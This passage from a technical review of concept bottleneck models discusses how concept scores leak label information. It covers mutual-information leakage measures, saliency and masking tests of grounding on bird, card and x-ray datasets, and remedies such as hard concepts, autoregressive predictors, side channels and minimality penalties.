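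These tests support using the measure to rank models by leakage, but they don't establish that its estimates in bits are accurate, because the researchers knew which way the leakage should change but did not compare the estimates with an exact value. They also report preliminary results for jointly trained CBMs with different concept weights, where the measure behaved as they expected.

Measuring the concepts together also misses some leakage, because I(Y;Ĉ|C) is always zero when the concept set is complete. The set is complete for both Shapes3D models in the first table, so the measure is zero for both, even though one of them lost 67 points of accuracy when it received true concepts. The CTL detected the leak in that model because it compares each score only with its own concept.

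### Concept embeddings

Parisini and colleagues also studied concept embedding models, using a vector of 16 numbers for each concept, but could not apply the CTL to the vectors directly. The error in a mutual information estimate depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting the estimate for a yes-or-no concept from the estimate for a vector would mix leakage with estimation error.

Data become sparse as dimensions are added. If 5,900 images, about half of the CUB dataset, are spread evenly along a line, three neighbouring images take up about 0.05% of its length. If they are spread evenly through a 16-dimensional cube, a smaller cube containing three of them has sides 62% as long as the full cube's, so "nearest neighbours" are hardly near each other. The problem is less severe for real vectors, which are not spread evenly, but it remains.

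Parisini and colleagues therefore compared embedding models only with one another. They measured how much information the vectors contained about the label, as a share of the label's entropy, without subtracting a baseline. Models whose vectors contained more label information had higher task accuracy, but concept accuracy was unrelated to either.

Putting more weight on the concepts reduces leakage in ordinary CBMs, but it did not do so here. When the researchers raised λ, or replaced predicted concepts with true ones more often during training, each vector contained more information about both its own concept and the others. The CTL and ICL of the concept probabilities fell. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the leaked information moves from the probabilities into the vectors. Where concepts are correlated, some of the rise in the vectors may not be leakage, because this measure does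 not subtract the information that the concepts naturally share.

Parisini and colleagues also found what they call alignment leakage, which is specific to models that see corrected concepts during training. A correction always selects whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the truth, so training can improve performance after corrections by putting more label information in that vector than in the other. They detected this difference on the three-coordinate task and the birds, but not on dSprites, Shapes3D or the skin lesions. Where it occurs, the extra label information in the selected vector may partly explain why predictions improve after a correction.

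### Measurements from 2026

More recent studies have applied the CTL and ICL to other kinds of model. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) trained CBMs that classify news articles from text and a photograph. A language model wrote the concepts, such as "athletic performance", and the researchers scored each article by its similarity to each concept. They divided the concepts into three groups by how accurately the trained CBM reproduced these scores. Concepts in the least accurate group had significantly higher CTLs than the rest, and concepts with a high CTL also tended to have a high ICL.

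Both findings are partly built into the measures. The target for each concept was a real number, so a model that reproduced the targets exactly could not leak, and any shift towards the label counted as a concept error. With yes-or-no concepts, the link between leakage and concept error can disappear, as it did in Parisini's matched pairs. The CTL and the ICL are related because two concept scores that both leak the label share that information. The targets came from other neural networks, so they may also contain unintended information about the label. The CTL measures only what the CBM adds to the information already in the targets.

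On the news articles, with the smaller of two underlying networks, Moreau and colleagues measured a CTL of 0.027 for an independently trained CBM and of 0.377 and 0.388 for two jointly trained designs, which fits the theory that joint training rewards leakage. On a text-only news dataset, an independently trained CBM had a CTL of 0.028 and an ICL of 0.005 with the smaller network, but 0.922 and 0.004 with the larger one. If nearly every concept score almost determined the category, the scores would share most of that information and the ICL should be much higher. The CTL of 0.922 is therefore more likely to be a misprint or a failed estimate than a real leak.

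*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) compared four architectures on the artificial task of sorting pictures of fictional robots into two types. A known formula assigns the type from body parts such as the head, mouth and feet, and it depends on whether the feet are pointed or flat. The concept list instead names six specific foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots have feet of some other shape, so the concepts leave out relevant information about those robots. The researchers trained each architecture once for this measurement.

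| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors, had the highest leakage on both measures. Each model was trained only once, so the small lead over the concept embedding model may be due to chance. The embedding model's figure is also hard to interpret. If it describes the concept probabilities, it leaves out what the vectors contain, and if it describes the vectors, it is subject to the errors that led Parisini and colleagues to avoid this comparison.

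With 12 concepts, the plain CBM's average CTL of 0.052 could mean that every concept leaks a little, or that one concept has a CTL of 0.63 and the other eleven have none. Someone deciding which concept scores to trust would need the individual values.

The CTL measures the information available in a concept score, whether or not the label predictor uses it, so the figure does not mean that the plain CBM used the leaked information. Skirzyński and colleagues trained the plain CBM's label predictor on the true concepts, so it could not learn a hidden code in the scores. The extra information here may come from foot detectors that respond a little to similar shapes they were not trained on.

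The energy-based CBM has the opposite problem. It scored almost zero, but until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the label directly from its encoding of the image. The concept scores don't need to carry extra information about the label because the prediction doesn't use them. A low CTL therefore suggests that a model relies faithfully on its concepts only if changing the concept scores also changes the predicted label.

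## Tests of what in the image drives a concept score

A score for "wing colour" should depend on the wing. To check whether it does, researchers trace the score back to individual pixels, or change part of the image and see whether the score changes. Measuring mutual information can show that a score contains too much information, but not which part of the image that information comes from.

These tests check whether a concept score is grounded, meaning that it depends on the part of the image that shows the concept. A lack of grounding is a different fault from leakage. Suppose that in some set of photographs, every bird with red wings has a red tail and no other bird does. A network could then score "red wing" from the tail alone and output exactly 1 or 0, correctly every time. The score carries no more information than the true concept, so it doesn't leak, but it isn't grounded. Another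 network might use only the wing and give brighter reds a slightly higher score. That score is grounded, but it leaks if some red-winged species have brighter wings than others.

The two faults often occur together, because a network that recognises the species can use it to predict every concept.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each pixel by how much it contributes to an output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a gradual path from an uninformative image to the real one.

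Margeloiu and colleagues applied several saliency methods to CUB photographs whose concepts the models had predicted correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened with independent training as well as joint training, so the label loss can't be the only cause. But the researchers suspected that existing saliency methods were poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, in which case the maps might not show what the models used.

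Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, measured the mismatch. CUB marks parts such as the beak and the tail with a point in each photograph, and they measured the distance from that point to the most relevant pixel. With layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a score among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels, the average distance was around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. Always choosing the centre of the image would give an average of 114 pixels if the parts were spread evenly over it, and less if they tended to be near the middle.

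Integrated Gradients gave a distance about a third longer for the same model, so some of the error comes from the attribution method. In the maps from each method, the bird's eyes were often highly relevant whatever the concept, which later work helps to explain.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced a benchmark for whether a concept's score comes from the matching part of the image. For each image that contained a concept, they centred a box of fixed size on the peak of the concept's saliency map and checked whether the annotated part lay inside it. They averaged the results into a score between 0 and 1, and earlier CBMs scored poorly. In a separate example that doesn't depend on a saliency method, a CBM gave one bird a probability of 86.4% for "gray forehead", and still gave 82.7% after they removed the head from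 the picture.

### Changing and masking parts of the image

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this more systematically. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine it. Their harshest test searches for the change outside that region that moves the score the most. For concept j and image x, it measures

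max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|,

where x′ can be any image that matches x inside the region.

They ran this test on synthetic pictures with a triangle or a square in each of up to eight positions. The shapes were independent, so one could not be predicted from another. Every network predicted all the concepts perfectly, but changes outside a concept's region could move its score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Penalising large weights or training on altered images did not solve the problem without reducing accuracy. Nor did adding a side channel, which Havasi and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for leakage.

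The search can produce images unlike anything in the training data, so it shows that other regions can affect a score, but not that they do so in ordinary photographs. A milder test blacks out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept. The next table gives the average change in the concept score on the CUB bird images and on COCO, a set of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

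| Dataset and model | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, plain CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB, probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO, plain CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the birds, concept scores changed by almost the same amount whichever part the researchers masked. The average change was small, but this is less informative because the average includes absent concepts. If a bird doesn't have red wings, hiding its wings shouldn't change the score for "red wing". However, when Raman and colleagues looked only at confident predictions about the tail's colour and shape, even large masks over the tail barely changed those predictions.

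They recommend embedding and probabilistic models partly because the adversarial search changed these models' scores less. The bird results don't support this advice. A grounded score should change when the bird part it describes is hidden, but these models' scores barely changed under either mask.

A theorem in the same study explains how a predictor can do well without looking at the part at all. Suppose that other concepts provide s clues to the concept in question. Each clue is present in at least a share β of the images and, when present, gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. A predictor that uses only these clues can then have an error of at most

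α + (1 − β)^s.

With five clues, each present in half the images and right 98% of the time, the bound is 0.02 + 0.5⁵, or about 5%. The second term is the chance that no clue is present, which assumes that the clues occur independently. If the five clues always appeared together, they would be no better than one. The theorem suggests that training data with more varied combinations of concepts should help, because the variety makes each clue less reliable.

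### Whether better labels help

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the problem came from the CUB labels rather than the models. They created several versions of a playing-card dataset, each with 10,000 images. Each image shows three cards. The concepts are the cards, and the class is the hand's rank in three-card poker. Every card that the concept labels mark as present is visible in the image.

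One version used cards drawn at random from the full pack, and another used hands chosen so that the ranks were equally common. In both, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the correct card. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was only 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give.

A third version used class-level labels and only 11 cards, so every straight flush consisted of the two, three and four of hearts. The network predicted most concepts from the wrong cards. The labels were still accurate, so label errors can't explain the failure. Since the two and the four of hearts always appeared together, training did not favor linking "two of hearts" to one card over the other. The four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands, was one of the few concepts the network linked to the right card.

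The class-level model had the highest concept accuracy of the three, at 99.99%, so accuracy did not reveal the problem. Its oracle impurity score was also only slightly higher than the others', at 0.26 compared with 0.19 and 0.21.

The results on real chest x-rays were less clear. Furby and colleagues used CheXpert, with 13 observations such as "fracture" and "edema" as concepts. Software had extracted the training labels from radiology reports, and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present. With instance-level labels, the saliency maps differed between concepts and often overlapped the areas that radiologists had outlined. For the class-level models, they kept only x-rays with the most common combinations of findings, and the maps looked alike for every concept. But even with instance-level labels, the average share of relevance inside the outlined areas was below 40% for every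 concept, and the class-level models did better on "lung opacity". Better labels are therefore enough on clean synthetic images, but the x-ray results are only mildly encouraging.

### What the CUB labels can support

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the bird dataset's class-level labels with the original annotations of each photograph for the same 112 attributes. The two agree on about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Keeping only the annotations that crowdworkers were most certain about raises agreement to just 84%.

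Some attributes are hidden by the bird's pose. Others vary within a species, as in mallards, where males and females look different but share one set of labels. Crowdworkers also make mistakes, and only one person annotated each photograph. In about 65% of the disagreements, the annotator saw an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent. Hidden parts cause the opposite kind of disagreement, so they can account for at most about 35% of the total.

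A predictor that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score 82% against the class-level labels, whereas CBMs reach about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can get far above 82% only by predicting typical attributes that are not visible in the photograph. That conclusion is too strong, because the majority vote removes some annotation errors, so a careful observer could agree with the class-level labels more often than a single crowdworker does. Their own comparison also suggests noise, since CBMs trained on class-level labels matched the per-image annotations slightly more often (81.1%) than CBMs trained on those annotations did (80.0%).

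They then trained three types of classifier to name the species from the true per-image attributes. The best, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time, while reported accuracies for CBMs regularly exceed 70%. This suggests that the rest of the CBMs' accuracy comes from something other than the concepts.

But a model can legitimately score above 37.5%. Errors in the annotations lower that figure. The annotations are also only yes or no, while a model can legitimately use finer evidence from the image, such as the exact length of a beak. And there are only about 24 training photographs per species from which to learn how noisy attributes relate to 200 species. Accuracy of 70% is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but not proof that it ignores its concepts.

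With class-level labels, the same 112 attributes give every species its own profile, so a concept vector can identify the species even when its scores are rounded to 0 or 1. For example, a network that recognises a crow by its beak in a photograph that hides the wings can output the crow's whole profile, including "black wing", and every entry will match the labels. Definitions of leakage that compare scores with true values don't count this as leakage, because the true values identify the species too.

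### Probing the concept scores

Saralajew and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions depend on its concept scores. They froze trained models and fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the species from the scores alone. If the probe does much worse than the model, the model probably uses information that the scores lack. They also fitted probes to rounded scores and, for concept embedding models, to the vectors that represent the concepts. They trained both kinds of model on each type of label.

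| Model and labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Joint CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | |
| Embedding model, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Joint CBM, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | |

With per-image labels, the embedding model was 15 points more accurate than a probe on its concept probabilities, while a probe on its concept vectors was as accurate as the model. Someone who reads only the probabilities therefore misses much of what the prediction depends on.

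The embedding model's 7-point gap with class-level labels is less conclusive. The plain CBM also shows a gap, of 3.6 points, although its label predictor receives only the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that this gap may partly reflect the difference between training a label predictor jointly and fitting a probe afterwards. A similar error could account for about half of the embedding model's gap.

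In the bottom row, the per-image CBM's rounded scores identified 52% of the species, compared with 37.5% for the true per-image attributes. The probe can't distinguish between two possible explanations for this difference. The model's mistakes may depend on the species, for instance if it wrongly predicts "striped wing" in nearly every photograph of one sparrow. The network may also average out the annotators' mistakes, in which case some of the difference is a real improvement.

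### Four design choices

Saralajew and colleagues next asked how information about the species gets into the scores. They identified four choices in the design of a CBM that could let it in:

- The receptive field is the area of the image that can affect a given feature. In standard networks it covers most or all of the image, so a wing score can draw on the beak or the background.
- Most CBMs compute all concept scores from one shared set of features, which encourages features that are useful for many concepts at once.
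- A standard score is the dot product of a feature vector g and a concept's weight vector w, which equals ‖w‖ ‖g‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. A longer feature vector can therefore raise many scores at once without matching any of the concepts better.
- Joint training lets the label loss change the concept scores.

They restricted the receptive field by using BagNets, image networks in which each feature depends on a small square patch. The number in a BagNet's name is the patch's width in pixels, and the full image is 224 pixels wide. The model scores each concept at every position and keeps the highest score. All the models in the next table use class-level labels and the cosine alone as the score. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the species from the frozen concept scores.

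| Network | Features | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (whole image) | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-50 (whole image) | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
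| BagNet-33 | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |

The receptive field had the largest effect. Replacing the whole image with 33-pixel patches cut species accuracy from 72% to 43%. Losing illegitimate context can explain only part of this drop, because small patches also make some concepts, such as the bird's shape, harder to see, and concept accuracy fell as well. The researchers acknowledge that changing the network may alter more than the receptive field.

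Joint training raised the figure for BagNet-33 from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell by 20 points. This comparison is cleaner because the network stayed the same. The species became easier to identify from the scores even though they described the bird less accurately, as expected if the label loss rewards leakage.

The other two choices have less support as sources of species information. Sharing features made both the concepts and the species harder to predict. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to cosine scoring, which makes different concepts in the same patch compete for one direction. Every model in the table uses cosine scoring, so the table can't show its effect. In a separate experiment on a standard CBM, vector lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores, and removing them reduced task accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. Length may therefore carry species information,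 but that model was far weaker than a typical CBM to begin with, and cosine scores from the shared ResNet-50 features still identified 65% of the birds.

The researchers take the closeness of 43% to the reference value of 37.5% as a sign that the restricted scores carry about as much information as the annotations. The match is partly luck, because the 43% comes from a model trained on class-level labels, which could support 100%, while the 37.5% comes from per-image annotations. The same design trained on per-image annotations reached 25%.

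### The head as a substitute for the wing and tail

Each BagNet score comes from a single patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could locate the evidence for it exactly, without a saliency method. They checked how often the centre of the patch was within about 34 pixels of the annotated part, counting only concepts that were present and correctly predicted.

| Part that the concept describes | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
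|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model mostly predicted wing, body and tail concepts from the head. The head is a good clue to the species, and under these labels the species determines every concept. A small receptive field limits how much of the image a score can use, but the labels determine which patch is most useful. Per-image labels reduced this reliance on the head but did not remove it. Tails and legs remained a problem, perhaps because they are small and often at the edge of the bird.

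The occlusion tests gave consistent results. The researchers blurred the part that each concept describes and compared the drop in its score with the drop from blurring a random area. In the BagNet-33 model with class-level labels, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the described part lowered the score by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than blurring a random area. The average drop was 0.755 for concepts on the head but only 0.135 for the others.

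In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the part the concept describes lowered the score by only 0.034, which was 0.017 more than blurring a random area did, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The vectors evidently changed while the probabilities stayed almost the same. The test doesn't prove that the network ignored the part, because even a large change in a logit barely moves a probability near 1. But a person looking at the probabilities couldn't tell why the prediction changed.

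Such a person would also have trouble correcting the model. If the "curved beak" score has come to represent a species, the label predictor uses a correction to that score as evidence about the species. Saralajew and colleagues expect this to undermine interventions but did not test whether it does.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

Masks and blurs create unnatural pictures. Testing a model on new combinations of parts avoids this problem and still shows whether it infers one part from another, because a model that infers the wing from the beak will get the wing wrong. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *What You See Is What You Certify*, using FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in 50 classes, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, tail and feet. They left 10 classes out of training but made sure that every variant of every part still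 appeared in the other 40.

On familiar classes, a joint CBM identified each part correctly 94% to 99% of the time. On the new classes, its accuracy was 81% for the wing, 72% for the beak and 26% for the tail. In 75% of its mistakes, it predicted a variant that usually accompanied one of the bird's other parts, compared with the 60% expected from how common the variants were. Hiding the other part made this kind of answer 5.5 percentage points less common. These effects are modest, so cues from one particular other part explain only some of the errors.

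Ngo and colleagues then compared the part readings with the correct table of all 50 classes. The system names a class only if exactly one class fits the readings. The table below shows how often that class was wrong for birds from the new classes. In the original version of the training, the first three models learned a value for every part, including parts missing from the picture. In the second version, they learned only from visible parts, and the system ignored readings for parts that a separate detector could not find. The models given crops worked this way in both versions.

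| Model | Original training | Visible parts only |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 93.3% | 60.1% |
| Concept embedding model | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| One network per part, each seeing the whole image | 33.0% | 5.6% |
| One network per part, each seeing only a crop of that part | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Restricting each network to its own part almost eliminated the errors, but labels that match what is visible also made a large difference. These labels and the detector together cut the error of the separate whole-image networks from 33% to under 6%, so a network that can see the entire bird doesn't necessarily infer one part from another.

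Using context helps on familiar birds. Many of the pictures lack at least one part, and the joint CBM, which can guess the missing part from the others, named 69.6% of the familiar birds correctly, compared with 60.5% for the networks that saw only crops. Ordinary test sets contain the same combinations as the training data, so this guessing raises scores on them. Isolating the parts helped much less on real images. On photographs of traffic signs with new combinations of features, it reduced the error rate from 99.8% to 67%, and most of the remaining errors were misread pictograms.

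## What is lost when the leak is blocked

If a model depends on extra information in its concept scores, blocking that information should lower its task accuracy. The size of the drop is an estimate of how much the information contributed to accuracy. Most remedies for leakage can provide this estimate if they change nothing else that affects accuracy.

### Hard concepts

The most direct remedy is to give the label predictor only zeros and ones. Simple thresholding does this, but it treats a doubtful concept and a certain one alike. The averaging method of Havasi and colleagues, known as marginalising, keeps the uncertainty. For an image x, a list of concepts c and a label y, the prediction is

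p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(y|c),

where the sum runs over every possible list.

In a constructed example, the concept predictor gives "red wing" a probability of 0.8 and "curved beak" a probability of 0.6, and a bird belongs to species A only if it has both. Thresholding turns both concepts into 1, so species A gets a probability of 1. Averaging over the possible combinations of concept values gives species A a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Real models have too many combinations to average over all of them, since 22 concepts have about 4.2 million and 112 concepts have about 5 × 10³³. Havasi and colleagues therefore draw 200 combinations at random from the predicted probabilities and average over those.

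The label predictor learns from true concepts, so it cannot learn that a probability of 0.92 means one species and 0.97 another. The average still shifts when a probability changes, but only by the amount that follows from the relation between true concepts and labels.

Hard concepts can still leak when the concept predictor's mistakes depend on the label, though Makonnen and colleagues describe leakage from hard concepts as weaker.

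### Why hard models lose accuracy

Havasi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of hard models to two causes. One is an incomplete concept set, which soft models can make up for by leaking. The other is that an ordinary concept predictor estimates each concept separately, so it can't represent how concepts depend on each other.

Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal that has either fur or scales, with equal probability. A model that predicts each concept separately gives both a probability of 0.5. When concept lists are sampled from these probabilities, a quarter contain both fur and scales, and a quarter contain neither. The training data included no such animals, so the label predictor's answers for half of the samples are arbitrary. A soft model can learn that two scores of 0.5 indicate this ambiguity.

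Their solution is an autoregressive concept predictor, which predicts the concepts one after another and uses the earlier ones as additional inputs:

p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) × p(c₂|x, c₁) × p(c₃|x, c₁, c₂) × …

Once the model has sampled "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero. Corrections need an extra step, because a person may correct a concept that comes late in the order. The method samples the other concepts as usual, then weights each sampled list by the probability the model gave to the corrected value. If someone sets "scales" to present, lists with fur get a weight near zero, and the estimate for fur falls even though the model predicted fur before scales.

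Havasi and colleagues tested this on the CUB birds and on 796,250 time steps of hospital records from 17,289 patients in the MIMIC-III database. The hospital label is an early warning score from 0 to 15 that adds up points for abnormal vital signs, such as three for severely low blood pressure and one for a mild fever. The records had no concept labels, so they built 22 concepts from the vital signs. Both concept sets are complete. Concept accuracy in the table is the share of cases in which every concept is right, which is much stricter than the usual average over concepts.

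| Model | Hospital, all concepts right | Hospital, label right | Birds, all concepts right | Birds, label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
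| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

On the hospital records, the joint model with λ = 1 and the plain hard model predicted the concepts equally well, but the joint model was 1.4 points more accurate on the label. The autoregressive model was more accurate on the label than the joint model, without using soft scores. Most of the soft models' gain on these records therefore seems replaceable by knowledge of how the concepts are related.

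The bird results are harder to interpret because the soft models had a linear label predictor and trained for 60 passes through the data, while the plain hard model had a two-layer label predictor and trained for 150. The hard model got all the concepts right 68.0% of the time, against 48.1% for the soft independent model. Longer training is a more likely reason for this gap than leakage, which can't explain it because neither model used the label to train its concept predictor.

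The joint model in the λ = 0.01 row named 82% of the birds correctly but got all 112 attributes right in only 0.1% of the photographs. Koh and colleagues' joint model with the same λ got slightly fewer attributes wrong on average than their sequential model. If the same holds in this replication, the sequential model's errors are concentrated in about half of the photographs, while the joint model has a few in nearly every one. That pattern would fit a network that gives up accuracy on some attributes to encode the species.

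The autoregressive model's two bird figures, 81.4% and 81.7%, are nearly equal. With class-level labels, a network that recognises the species and then lists that species' attributes would produce the same pattern. The autoregressive model's high concept accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it detects each attribute separately.

The models differed more clearly in how they responded to corrections than in accuracy. The sequential and joint soft models got worse as the researchers supplied true concepts, and still mislabelled cases when they had all of them. The hard models and the soft independent model improved, and the autoregressive model did best on both datasets. But training it on the bird dataset took about 4.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model.

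### A side channel for the missing information

For incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed binary concepts z, which the network learns from the label alone. They used 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. The label predictor receives both the named and the unnamed concepts, and training maximises

log p(c|x) + log E[p(y|c, z)],

where E is the average over values of z sampled from the image. The label can't influence the named concepts through this loss, because the second term uses their true values.

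To predict without the side channel, the model uses a small additional network that guesses z from the named concepts instead of taking it from the image. Comparing predictions with and without the channel also gives an estimate of the completeness score, I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X), which is 1 for a complete concept set. Each term in the ratio is roughly the label's entropy minus the label predictor's average loss. If the entropy is 1.10 nats and the loss is 0.10 with z taken from the image and 0.55 with z guessed from the concepts, completeness is (1.10 − 0.55) / (1.10 − 0.10) = 0.55. An image network that extracts too little from the image makes a concept set look more complete than it is.

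Havasi and colleagues trained models on growing subsets of the concepts. Their hard model with a side channel was about as accurate as the soft joint model when the channel was on, and its accuracy matched that of a hard model trained without one when the channel was off. They conclude that the channel carries precisely the information that the soft model leaks. Equal accuracy doesn't prove this, because two models can be equally accurate using different information. But the difference in accuracy with the channel on and off does show how much this model gained from information missing from its concepts.

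Completeness rose towards 1 as they added concepts. On the bird data, it reached 1 before the accuracy obtainable from the true concepts peaked. Their explanation is that some attributes, such as belly colour, are hidden in some photographs. The true values of these attributes help to identify the species, but a model could not have obtained them from the image.

### Whether the channel can be kept in check

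One objection to a side channel is that the label still depends on unnamed information, and nothing forces the model to use its concepts where they are sufficient. Havasi and colleagues reply that users can see how much the model relies on the channel and can switch it off when they need a full explanation. Correcting concepts also remained about as effective as it was in a model trained on the complete concept set, except on the bird dataset when only one or two groups had been corrected.

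Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, argue that completeness is the wrong thing to measure. It indicates how much information the channel contains beyond the concepts, not how much the model uses the channel. For example, a linear label predictor could have a weight of zero on every concept and a large weight on one side-channel unit. If the concepts determine the label, completeness is 1, even though the prediction does not depend on them.

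Their alternative, the Sidechannel Independence Score, is the share of inputs for which the model predicts the same label with the channel on and off. Turning the channel off means replacing its output with the same value for every input. The score is easy to understand, but they overstate its precision on small test sets. For a score of 60% on 1,000 images, they give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

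They applied the score to five kinds of side-channel model on two tasks. The first was to predict whether a celebrity is recorded as male, young or attractive from the other CelebA attributes, which are not sufficient for the prediction. The second was to add two handwritten digits, using the digits as concepts, which are enough to determine the sum. All the models used hard concepts. When trained for accuracy alone, the models relied heavily on the side channel, even on the addition task, where a flexible label predictor could have computed the sum from the concepts.

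Debot and Marra then added a penalty for disagreement between predictions with the channel on and off. On the addition task, models with a flexible label predictor could reach high accuracy with almost no help from the channel. On CelebA, users could choose how much accuracy to give up for independence from the channel, and the loss was sometimes very small. In a linear model for "young", the penalty moved much of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair" but lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, so much of the original reliance on the channel had been unnecessary.

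On the addition task, models with a linear label predictor could not be both accurate and independent of the side channel. The concepts contained all the information needed, but a weighted sum can't compute the answer from them. The side channel made up for this by supplying combinations of concepts. In such cases, the accuracy lost by closing the channel reflects the simplicity of the label predictor and is not evidence that concepts are missing.

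### Penalising everything except the concept

A soft score can also stay in place if training removes its extra content. Almudévar and colleagues do this by penalising scores that are not minimal, meaning scores that contain anything besides their own concept. To the usual task and concept losses they add

γ Σⱼ D(p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ)),

where zⱼ is the score for concept j, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first distribution describes the score given the image, and the second describes it given only the true concept.

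In practice, the network adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, and the penalty pulls the score before noise towards 3 if a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The divergence is then half the squared distance from that target. Under the concept loss alone, a logit of 20 could hide information in its later digits with almost no penalty, but the divergence adds a penalty of 144.5γ. The noise also obscures small differences. If cats score 3.1 for "fur" and dogs 2.9, someone who sees one noisy score can name the right animal only 54% of the time.

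The table gives their results for five datasets from which they left out concepts. "Leak" is the reduction in uncertainty described earlier, for the omitted factors that help determine the label. The last column is for a hard autoregressive model. AwA2 is a set of animal photographs.

| Dataset | Leak, plain CBM | Leak, strong penalty | Task accuracy, plain CBM | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty | Hard model |
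|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 46.0% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 32.2% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| CUB birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 90.1% | 88.7% | 89.9% |

The drops of 75 and 70 points on the first two datasets are convincing estimates of how much the leak contributed. Every model still predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy, so the penalty did not damage the concepts. The hard model, which blocks the extra information by a different method, scored within a point of the model trained with the strong penalty on both datasets. If training difficulties had caused the drops, the two methods would be unlikely to agree so closely.

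The Shapes3D results also show that a model may need little leakage to stay accurate. The weak penalty cut the measured leak from 18.1% to 2.5%, but task accuracy stayed at 100%. The measure covers information about the omitted factors, floor and wall colour, and a score can encode the label without revealing much about either.

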